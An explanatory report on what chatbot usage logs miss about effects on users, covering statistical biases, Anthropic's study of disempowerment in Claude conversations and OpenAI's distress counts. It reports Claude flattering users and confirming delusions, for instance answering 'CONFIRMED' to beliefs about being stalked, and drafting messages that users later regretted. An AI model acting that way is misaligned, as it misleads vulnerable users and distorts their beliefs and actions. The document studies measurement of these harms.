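# What AI Usage Logs Miss About Effects on Users

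## What usage logs record and what they leave out

A usage log is a software company's automatic record of what people do in its product. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), log the conversations and learn how their products affect people mainly from these logs. The logs are enormous. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*).

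Usage logs rely on event-based telemetry, which adds an entry only when someone does something in the product. They record nothing between the time a user closes the app and the time they return. If the user sleeps badly, quits a job or loses touch with a friend during that time, the log looks the same as it would if they had a pleasant weekend. Anthropic has acknowledged that it previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions.

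### What creates an entry

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fairly full list of what the company collects. It covers content, including prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and data from any services the user has connected, and account details such as date of birth and payment history. The company also records the date and time of each request, the features used, the type of device, a rough location, and when the user submits feedback on a response. Outside the conversation, advertisers may pass on information about purchases, and the in-app browser may supply browsing data. But a purchase is also an event, and the list includes nothing about how a person felt on a day when they did nothing the company could record.

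Ratings can also change what a company keeps. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said that when a user rated an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stored the related conversation with the rating.

The provider adds labels to these raw records. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and took one message from each. An automated tool removed identifying details, and a language model then classified the message into one of 24 categories, such as "Tutoring or Teaching" or "Relationships and Personal Reflection", using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read any of the messages. Each label is a guess at what the user wanted, which the researchers acknowledge they never observe directly.

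In this report, a session is one continuous stretch of use. The provider chooses the rule for dividing use into sessions, for instance that a session ends after half an hour of inactivity. The unlogged interval is the time between two sessions, for which the provider has no record of the user. A self-report is a person's own answer about their behaviour or feelings.

Companies can attach self-reports to logs. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI surveyed users through a pop-up in ChatGPT and used an account identifier to link heavy users' answers to their message counts and classifier labels. This adds self-reported feelings to the record, but only from people who open ChatGPT. Anthropic built an interviewing tool because its earlier research had shown far more about what people use Claude for than about how Claude's answers affect them.

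Logs are still the best evidence available for many questions. They can be large enough to count rare uses. Chatterji and colleagues classified 0.4% of messages as games and role play, which would amount to a handful of people in an ordinary survey but comes to roughly 4,400 messages in a sample of 1.1 million. Logs can also correct impressions that anecdotes create. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders, compiled by hand from online posts and articles, put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT sample. Logs also record exactly when people use AI. In its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and that recipe requests at 6 p.m. run at 2.3 times their average rate. Tax questions were eight times as common on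 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Because logs don't rely on memory, they also avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own use.

### One user's week

Suppose Ruth works at a dental practice, and her manager has just cut her hours. The table compares her usage log for one week with what happened in her life that week. The labels come from the ChatGPT study.

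| Day | What the log contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 21:10–21:32, 9 messages, "How-To Advice" | Ruth asks how to deal with the manager. |
| Tuesday | 20:05–20:40, 14 messages, "Personal Writing or Communication", one thumbs up | The chatbot advises a firm complaint and drafts it. Ruth sends it from her own email account. |
| Wednesday | 00:50–01:35, 22 messages, "Relationships and Personal Reflection" | The manager has replied coldly. Ruth goes over it with the chatbot, puts the phone down and lies awake until four. |
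| Thursday | 19:30–20:20, 25 messages, "Relationships and Personal Reflection" | On Thursdays Ruth usually rings her friend Ines. This week she talks to the chatbot. |
| Friday | Nothing | Ruth tries another company's chatbot, which encourages her to resign. |
| Saturday | Nothing | She resigns, and quarrels with her sister about it. |
| Sunday | Nothing | She decides that Tuesday's advice began the trouble and never opens the first chatbot again. |

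The four sessions total 152 minutes, about 1.5% of the week. An analyst with only the middle column would see that the user came back four days in a row, wrote more each time and liked an answer, all good results by most measures of a product's success.

The analyst could guess at some of the rest. Messages at 1:30 a.m. suggest that Ruth slept little that night, but the analyst can't tell from them whether the conversation kept her up or she was awake anyway and reached for her phone. Anthropic's 5 a.m. peak in sleep questions has the same ambiguity, since only people who are awake at that hour can ask.

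If Ruth had deleted her account on Sunday, the middle column would have shrunk as well. OpenAI's policy is to remove deleted conversations and accounts from its systems within 30 days, except for data it must keep for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations and deactivated accounts from their sample, along with logged-out users and people who had opted out of model training. There are good privacy reasons for all of this, but it means that a user who leaves angry enough to delete everything also removes the evidence from their earlier conversations.

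### Where harms fall

Some harm is visible in the chat logs themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the messages need little interpretation, such as those in which users declare their love for the chatbot or write that someone is watching them. Journalists had investigated and confirmed the events behind some of these logs. A provider can look for this kind of harm without waiting for a complaint. However, the study excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so it cannot indicate how often people suffer such harm without it showing in their chats.

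Other harm comes from something the user does later. The log contains the draft of Ruth's complaint, but not whether she sent it or what the manager wrote back. The provider can still learn the outcome if the user returns and describes it, as Ruth did on Wednesday. But users may not return, link the result to the advice or bother to mention it, and those with bad results may do so at a different rate from those with good ones. The tone of a conversation doesn't show what happened afterwards either. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) had chatbots talk with people who posted toxic comments on Reddit, and found that whether a conversation was hostile or reflective did not meaningfully predict how the person later behaved.

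Slow changes in mood, belief or skill are harder to detect in usage logs. Over six months a user might grow gloomier, become more convinced of an odd theory, or get worse at writing emails unaided, while every session looks ordinary. An analyst could compare January's messages with June's, but the differences would be hard to interpret. More requests for help with emails could mean that the user's skill is fading or that their job now involves more emails. Asking the user may not help much either, because someone whose beliefs have drifted will usually think the new ones are correct and see nothing to report.

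Chat logs are also very poor at showing displacement, which happens when AI use takes the place of an activity or contact, such as Ruth's phone call to Ines. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes this path in survey data, where sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the loss. A call that nobody makes produces no log entry. Ruth could type that she ought to have rung Ines, but only if she noticed that she hadn't, and she may not.

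Harm can also occur on another service or affect another person. When Ruth's second chatbot encourages her to resign, the first company has no record of that encouragement, and the second has no record of the complaint that led up to it. People seem to use different chatbots for different things. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five platforms, found that requests for information made up 34.2% of the total on ChatGPT, 38.3% on Gemini and 42.8% on Grok. Those figures compare platforms and do not follow the same people across them, so they only suggest how individuals might divide their use. Even a single company may be unable to connect all of a person's conversations because, as Chatterji and colleagues note, one person may hold several accounts. Ruth could tell the first chatbot about the second, but her sister has no such opportunity because she was never part of the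 conversation, and if she has an account of her own, nothing connects it to Ruth's.

The last case is a user who stops using the product because it harmed them, which ends their usage record. Unless Ruth writes to customer support, the company won't learn from her why she left.

### Bad evenings and logged evenings

Usage logs cover only the hours when people use a chatbot, and people may open a chatbot because of the state an analyst wants to measure. The logged hours may therefore differ from the rest in that state. Statisticians call this informative observation, which means that whether a person is observed depends on the state being measured. If people opened chatbots at random moments, the logged hours would be a fair sample of all their hours, and an analyst could generalize from them despite the gaps.

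Take a user for whom 30% of evenings are bad. He opens the app on 60% of bad evenings, because he wants to talk, and on 10% of good ones. Over 100 evenings that gives 30 bad evenings, of which the log contains 18, and 70 good evenings, of which it contains seven. So there are 25 logged evenings, and 18 of them are bad:

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

If a man talks to an AI mostly on evenings when he is miserable, someone reading the log would think he is miserable most of the time. This would happen even if a classifier labeled every evening correctly, because the log leaves out the evenings when he didn't use the AI.

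The log can also understate how often the man is miserable. If he instead withdraws from everything on bad evenings, and opens the app on only 10% of them but 60% of good ones, the log contains three bad evenings and 42 good ones, so only about 7% of the logged evenings are bad. A change in habit can also look like a change in mood. If the man with the original habit starts using the chatbot for recipes and now opens it on half of his good evenings, the share of bad evenings in his log drops from 72% to 34%, even though he has as many bad evenings as before.

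In the first example, the log contains 18 bad evenings, seven good ones and 75 blanks. The true share of bad evenings could be anywhere from 18%, if every blank evening was good, to 93%, if every one was bad. Narrowing that range requires knowing or assuming something about the blank evenings beyond what the messages contain.

Medical records have the same problem, because they also grow when people turn up. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) counted the days in the previous year on which each of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics had a laboratory result or a medication order. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and other factors, patients whose disease was a constant threat to life had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. About a quarter of all the patients had no laboratory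 results. A researcher who keeps only patients with enough data therefore ends up studying sicker people, and a chatbot study that keeps only users with a long enough history will similarly over-represent the kind of person the product draws back most.

Epidemiologists call this pattern informed presence, and it can distort associations as well as averages. In *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied whether steroid use was associated with a viral infection in 271 children with transplanted organs. Doctors had tested some of the children for the infection far more often than others. In an analysis that ignored this uneven testing, the infection rate with steroids was 1.83 times the rate without. After a correction for the testing, the ratio fell to 1.37, and its range of uncertainty now included no difference. Anyone who uses only logged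 evenings to correlate a feature of chatbot use with distress runs the same risk.

Vader and colleagues used a correction called inverse intensity weighting, in which the analyst estimates how likely each observation was to occur and gives less likely ones more weight. In the first example, each logged bad evening would count 1/0.6 times and each logged good evening 1/0.1 times. The 18 bad evenings would then count as 30 and the seven good ones as 70, which recovers the true share of bad evenings, 30%.

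Weighting works there because the example supplied the 60% and the 10%. A real analyst has to estimate them from recorded history, and whether that is possible depends on who decides when an observation takes place. In *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2019) distinguish a "doctor's care" pattern from "patient self-selection". In the first, a doctor schedules the next appointment based on the last examination's findings, so the reasons for the visit are in the file and weighting can use them. In the second, patients come when they feel unwell or stay away when they think treatment is pointless, and their reasons are mostly missing from the file. Chatbot logs fit the second pattern almost entirely. Weighting also assumes that recorded history explains the timing of visits, which the observed records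 cannot verify (*Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data*, 2023).

*Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* (Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 44 medical studies that tracked patients through routine records. Of these, 86% reported too little for a reader to judge whether visit times were informative, and only one used a method designed to handle informative visit times. Statistical corrections may not be the best remedy anyway. Gasparini and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ordinary models that ignored visit timing had less bias than the special corrections, and adding some regularly scheduled visits reduced the bias further. For a chatbot, a scheduled visit would mean contacting people at set times whether or not they had opened the app.

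### When unhappy users leave

Leaving is the extreme case of informative observation, because a person who leaves is never observed again. Researchers call this loss of participants or users over time attrition. It biases results when those who leave differ from those who stay.

Suppose a log could give a correct well-being score, from 0 to 10, for each of 100 users. In the first month, 60 of them score 7 and 40 score 3, for an average of 5.4. Over the next month, all 100 people's well-being falls by half a point, and 30 of the low scorers stop using the product. The log now covers 60 people at 6.5 and 10 at 2.5, for an average of 5.9. The logged average has risen by half a point even though everyone got worse. The average for all 100 people would be 4.9, but the log no longer includes the 30 who left.

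Tracking each person instead of the monthly average would show part of this, because each of the 70 who stayed would show a decline. It would not show what happened to the 30 who left, who may have declined more.

Chatterji and colleagues plot daily messages per weekly active user for each group of people who signed up in the same quarter, and the line rises within every group. They attribute the rise to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses. Light users dropping out would also raise the line, because the average includes only people who were active that week. Dropouts cannot be the whole explanation, because people leaving can only reduce a group's total messages, and the earliest group's total dipped in 2023 and then climbed to its highest level yet. If the chart showed average mood among active users instead of messages, there would be no such total to check it against.

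In *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data*, Stefan and Pullenayegum (2025) measured the bias from ignoring why people leave, using real data from the depression trial STAR\*D. In the trial's first stage, patients took the antidepressant citalopram, and clinicians scored their symptoms from 0 to 27 at visits over about 12 weeks. Patients could leave early if the drug was not working or the side effects were intolerable. One analysis ignored why people left, and the other gave extra weight to patients who stayed although they resembled those who had gone. The two agreed for the first four weeks. After that, the weighted analysis showed worse average symptoms, until the two began to converge near week 12. Ignoring the departures therefore slightly overstated how much patients improved. The distortion was modest, but the trial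 had a visit schedule and a written reason for each early exit.

A chatbot provider has neither. The method needs the date on which each person dropped out, and most people who give up on a chatbot simply stop opening it, as Ruth did. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest counting patients who drift away as gone after a long enough silence, such as two years for a lupus patient whom a doctor should see every six months. That rule relies on knowing when the patient was due, and chatbot users have no schedule to keep. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (undated) warns of a similar problem in hospital records, where a patient who disappears for a long time and then returns can look like someone who merely had fewer visits, and where the absence of a recorded diagnosis does not mean the absence of disease. A ChatGPT user who has been silent for two months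 may have recovered and lost interest, or may be in hospital, and the provider's record is the same either way.

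## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, a team from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026). The team searched about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, for signs of a fairly subtle harm, in which the chatbot leads people away from their own judgment.

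### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. "Situationally" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner, for example, has little freedom but can still understand their situation and act on what matters to them. A conversation with a chatbot is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user towards any of the three conditions.

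The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs if a chatbot convinces this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Value judgment distortion occurs if it pressures them into putting economic needs above the environment when they don't really rank them that way. Action distortion occurs if they care about the forest but are short of time, and the public comment they ask the chatbot to write doesn't express their view.

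This definition excludes several of the harms from Ruth's week, including her sleepless night and the effect on her sister, because the study covers only the user's own beliefs, values and actions. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. People who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but the researchers do not consider them disempowered.

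A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values, and it doesn't record what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured mainly disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their illness, and so has the potential to override a patient's wishes even if they never do. Disempowerment is "actualized" when the distortion takes place, and the researchers looked for signs of this in what users wrote.

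The signs differ by form of distortion. Reality distortion requires the user to hold a false belief because of the AI and either say they acted on it or express real conviction ("I'm convinced now"). Regret is not required. Action distortion requires the user to have acted because of the AI and to either express regret or recognize that the action did not reflect their own judgment. Value judgment distortion requires the user to adopt a value from the AI and later disown it.

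### How the researchers got their percentages

The study relied on Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a tool that lets Anthropic's staff study conversations without reading them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as its topic. The tool then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Four layers protect privacy. The model that takes notes has instructions to omit private details, the tool discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, the model that summarizes the groups has the same instructions, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private details. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category.

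Sharma and colleagues began with 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to screen out plainly technical or factual conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims. The model was instructed to keep unclear cases, and it kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the three forms of disempowerment potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected would count as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion would count as severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Where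 the potential was moderate or severe, Opus checked the transcript for signs that harm had occurred.

The researchers had Opus describe the behavior in each of these conversations. Software converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, grouped them into clusters. A model then summarized each cluster, using typical phrases instead of exact quotations. The study took its examples from the clusters but calculated its percentages from the ratings of individual conversations.

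Privacy rules limited the study to analyzing each transcript separately. Several months of one person's chats would identify them far more easily than a single chat would, and Clio's protections exist to keep individuals out of the results. The limit is a matter of policy, since Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic traces results back to accounts when it investigates misuse. Under this policy, the researchers could not link advice a user got on Monday to the outcome the user described in a new chat on Wednesday.

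The researchers could check the classifiers only on conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, because rating an answer shares the conversation with Anthropic. One person read 50 of these and scored each on the three forms and the four amplifying factors, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would do it for every rating except "severe". The person and the model were also reading the same transcripts, so their agreement is not evidence of what happened to the user.

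In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screener threw out about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The screener kept 21.6% of the conversations in that test, about three times the share it kept in the main sample, so its miss rate in the main sample may have been different. The checks on actualized harm were much more limited. For reality and action distortion, the researchers adjusted the instructions until the model's ratings matched their own on "a handful" of real cases. They found no cases of value judgment distortion to test the model on.

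Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on one kind of conversation and then used them on another. Anthropic later found a weakness in this kind of checking. In spring 2026, it let three outside research groups run their own questions through the tool, each using about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those chats.

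### What the study found

The most common severe problem was reality distortion potential, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary lists severe rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, the other two forms. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each form. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

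The problems were concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude tended to agree with what users already suspected and seldom invented falsehoods itself. For instance, it answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them. Action distortion potential came most often from complete scripts. In one cluster, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending.

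Signs of actualized harm were rarer. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations. Users who had come to believe false things had canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people, and most still held those beliefs. Users in the action group had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actualized value judgment distortion.

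This zero doesn't mean much. To be counted, a user had to adopt a value from Claude, realize it wasn't really theirs, blame Claude for it and say so, all in one conversation. A user whose values shifted without their noticing couldn't be counted.

The rate of actualized harm rose with each of the four amplifying factors, most strongly with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. The researchers say this supports using the factors as warning signs, which seems reasonable. But a user who thinks of Claude as a partner is also more likely to come back and tell it how things went, so part of the increase may come from harm to these users being easier to see.

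To measure user approval, the researchers used a larger sample of conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of the whole sample, and to a higher share of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three forms. Among conversations with signs of actualized harm, approval was below average for actions and values, but this nearly follows from the criteria, because the model counted those cases only if the user expressed something like regret. (The model must have flagged some cases of actualized value distortion, since the researchers report an approval rate for them, but they had no confirmed example to check it against.) The result for reality distortion is more worrying, because users who had taken on false beliefs rated those conversations better than average.

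A company therefore can't conclude from a thumbs up that a conversation did the user good. Ruth gave hers on Tuesday, before her manager had replied. Ratings also matter because companies use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues took one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

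All these rates describe Claude in December 2025, when about 62% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current rates could be quite different. Anthropic has since reported that when people asked for guidance on relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic (flattering and too quick to agree) half as often as Opus 4.6.

### Is the count a lower bound?

Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actualized harm are probably a lower bound, because people may act on bad advice without ever realizing it was bad, or may realize it and never go back to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, and putting numbers on these steps gives an idea of how much the study could have missed.

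Suppose Claude drafts 1,000 personal messages that misrepresent what the users want to say. (All the numbers here are invented.) Users send 400 of them, so there are 400 cases of actualized action distortion. Half of those users, 200 people, come to regret it, and 60 of them (30%) go back to the same conversation. Half of the 60 tell Claude that they regret following its advice, and the model correctly classifies 80% of what they write. The study would count 24 of the 400 cases, or 6%.

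If the real pipeline also caught 6% of cases, the measured rate of 0.018% would imply a true rate of 0.30%, or about 4,500 conversations in the sample instead of 270. Other guesses give very different answers:

| | Generous guesses | Middle guesses | Harsh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User regrets the action | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Returns to the same conversation | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Says so and connects it to the AI | 70% | 50% | 40% |
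| Pipeline classifies it correctly | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| **Share of cases counted** | **30%** | **6%** | **0.8%** |
| **True rate implied by 0.018%** | **0.06%** | **0.30%** | **2.1%** |

None of the individual guesses seems absurd to me-

- and yet the highest answer is about 35 times the lowest. The potential ratings do set a rough ceiling. About 0.9% of conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, going by the rates in Anthropic's summary, and the pipeline looked for actualized harm only in those. A true rate of 2.1% would mean that more than half of the harm came from conversations with milder ratings. That could happen, since a single draft like Ruth's complaint might well get a rating of "mild".

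The study probably misses most cases because the user doesn't return to the same conversation. Its criteria require evidence that the AI's influence in that particular conversation led to the action, so a user who starts a new chat to complain may not count. The sample also covers only one week, so it excludes regret that came in January. The study would also have missed Ruth, who blames the chatbot on Sunday but never opens it again.

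Reality distortion is easier to detect than action distortion, because a user can write "you've opened my eyes" in their next message. Signs of actualized harm turned up in about 10% of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, but in only about 2% of the 13,172 with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Some of that gap is probably because users can more easily express conviction during a conversation than report regret later.

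A count can also be too high, because when real cases are very rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false cases than true ones. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,172 conversations it checked for action distortion, about 130 of the 270 cases it found would be false. At 2%, almost all of them could be false.

Sharma and colleagues argue that if the classifier were prone to false positives, they would have noticed many spurious cases while scanning the rated conversations for examples. This is a good argument against a high error rate, but it can't rule out a rate of 1% or 2%, which would be excellent for most purposes but is high enough to cause problems here.

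Missed cases and false cases partly cancel out. The published figure is a lower bound as long as the share of flagged cases that are real is at least the share of real cases that the pipeline flags. With the middle guesses, the pipeline flags 6% of real cases. If only one in ten of the 270 flagged cases were real, those 27 would imply 450 real cases in total, which is still more than 270. The lower-bound claim looks fairly safe for action distortion, since its criteria also require explicit regret.

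This is less certain for reality distortion. If the pipeline caught half of the people who adopted false beliefs, at least half of its 720 cases would have to be real, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. The model classified beliefs as false based only on the user's side of the story. A woman who writes that she is now convinced her husband is hiding money may be right. The criteria also include people whose existing delusions deepened during the conversation, and some of them might have become more convinced even without Claude. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group to test this, unlike the trials that followed up on people after they received a chatbot's advice.

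### Why the rate rose in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using rated conversations, which it keeps longer. They classified 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

New models probably don't fully explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the same time, but the rate climbed over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users also brought more personal topics to Claude, or at least rated more conversations about them, but this can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

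The rate may also have risen because the mix of people who give ratings changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them about code, and 20 of the others are disempowering, for a rate of 2%. Then a better model comes out, and half of the people with coding questions stop rating because they no longer have a failure to complain about. There are still 20 disempowering conversations, but now only 750 rated ones, so the rate rises by a third to 2.7%.

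Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their data fits it. Software development's share of rated conversations fell over the period, and the thumbs-up share of ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. This explanation would account for less of the increase within a topic like relationships, where few complaints were about broken code.

Signs of actualized reality distortion appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in ordinary conversations that December. The researchers warn against comparing the levels in the two samples because users choose which conversations to rate, which makes the rated ones unusual.

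Users may also have become more open about their problems. Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor, and the researchers doubt that people's lives became that much harder in a year. Someone who first mentioned their panic attacks in 2025 would look more vulnerable in the data than in 2024, even if the attacks had become less frequent.

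## OpenAI's counts of users in distress and its studies of emotional use

Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of users active that week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
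| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Psychosis means losing touch with reality, and mania is extreme energy and excitement. The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the totals at about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the number of people.

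### What the percentages count

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, which it calls taxonomies, and asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. A detection system then flags conversations that show those signs. OpenAI divides the number of users with flagged conversations by the number of people who used ChatGPT that week.

A weekly percentage can't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week. The percentage also gives someone who asked for one recipe the same weight as someone who talked for ten hours, although the second person had far more chances to mention how they felt. If millions of light users joined, all three percentages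 would probably fall even if nobody felt any better.

Each flagged user seems to account for only a few flagged messages. Going by the totals that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025, the average user sent about 26 messages a week. If that still held in October, the figures for psychosis and mania work out to about four flagged messages per flagged user. No psychiatrist would diagnose a stranger from four messages. (The same sum doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure covers only explicit ones.)

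False alarms are as much of a problem here as in Anthropic's study, and OpenAI says it has to accept some in order to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system catches 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others, a reported rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of 0.05%. If it instead wrongly flags 6 in 10,000 but still catches 80% of the real cases, the true rate is only about 0.013%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 and catches just 40% of the real cases, the true rate is 0.15%. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so all three true rates are possible.

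Even a perfect count of the signs would not give the rate of illness, because some people with psychosis never mention their delusions to a chatbot, and some people with no lasting illness write alarming things after three nights without sleep. The counts also omit other conditions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania partly because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression, so a user who is depressed but not suicidal may not fall into any of the three groups. Ruth, who lay awake until four and resigned three days later, would not fall into any of them either.

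How the chatbot reacts also affects what people write. OpenAI's October update expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT. This is probably good, but if some users tire of seeing hotline numbers and stop making dark remarks, the count of users in distress will fall even if nobody feels better.

The figures are even less informative about what ChatGPT caused. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and the 1.2 million presumably include some people ChatGPT helped, some it harmed and many for whom it made little difference. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how they would have fared without it. Attachment is a partial exception, since people have to use ChatGPT to become attached to it. But OpenAI is worried about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and a log includes information about those only if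 the user mentions them.

### Newer measurements

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer versions of these percentages for all users. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress. Applying the old percentage to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning, but this assumes that the share stayed the same. A new percentage might not show whether the share had changed, because OpenAI had warned in October that its methods would keep changing and that later figures might not be comparable.

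OpenAI has published more about how its models respond. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 out of 1 on a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, down from 0.944 for the model it replaced. In live traffic, it seemed to do slightly better than the old model, but OpenAI had low confidence in the difference because bad responses were so rare and the test was so small. Logs are well suited to measuring how models respond because they contain the responses. They are equally suited to OpenAI's estimate that its October update cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%.

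Logs are less useful for counting the cases that a company's detection system misses. ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm. In August 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, said it did not know how often these alerts fail. Two months later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures, along with OpenAI's first report on teen use.

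### Matching conversations to survey answers

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an early attempt to find out how users were doing as well as what they typed. It had two parts, a study of ordinary ChatGPT use and a four-week trial, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes both. ("Affective" here means emotional.)

The first part focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected voice to encourage emotional use. They compared two groups from late 2024. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and "control users" were a random sample of all voice mode users.

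The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five check for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. The others check for particulars, such as whether the user sought support or ChatGPT called the user "honey", and run only if a relevant broad classifier finds something. Otherwise, the software records the signs they check for as absent. The software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. It kept only the labels, and no researcher read the conversations.

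In mid-November 2024, the researchers used a pop-up to ask both groups 11 multiple-choice questions. They received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so people who never opened the website could not answer.

The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier labels for about 400 people, and the two broadly agreed. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or treated ChatGPT as human. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, which is useful because the researchers had validated each one on only a small set of examples.

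The classifier labels and survey answers matched less closely for heavy users. Power users triggered some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often as control users. Yet the two groups gave similar survey answers, and only a minority of either considered ChatGPT a friend. People may not like to admit to such a friendship, or pet names may mean less to them than the labels suggest. The power users who answered the survey may also not be the ones with the most emotional conversations.

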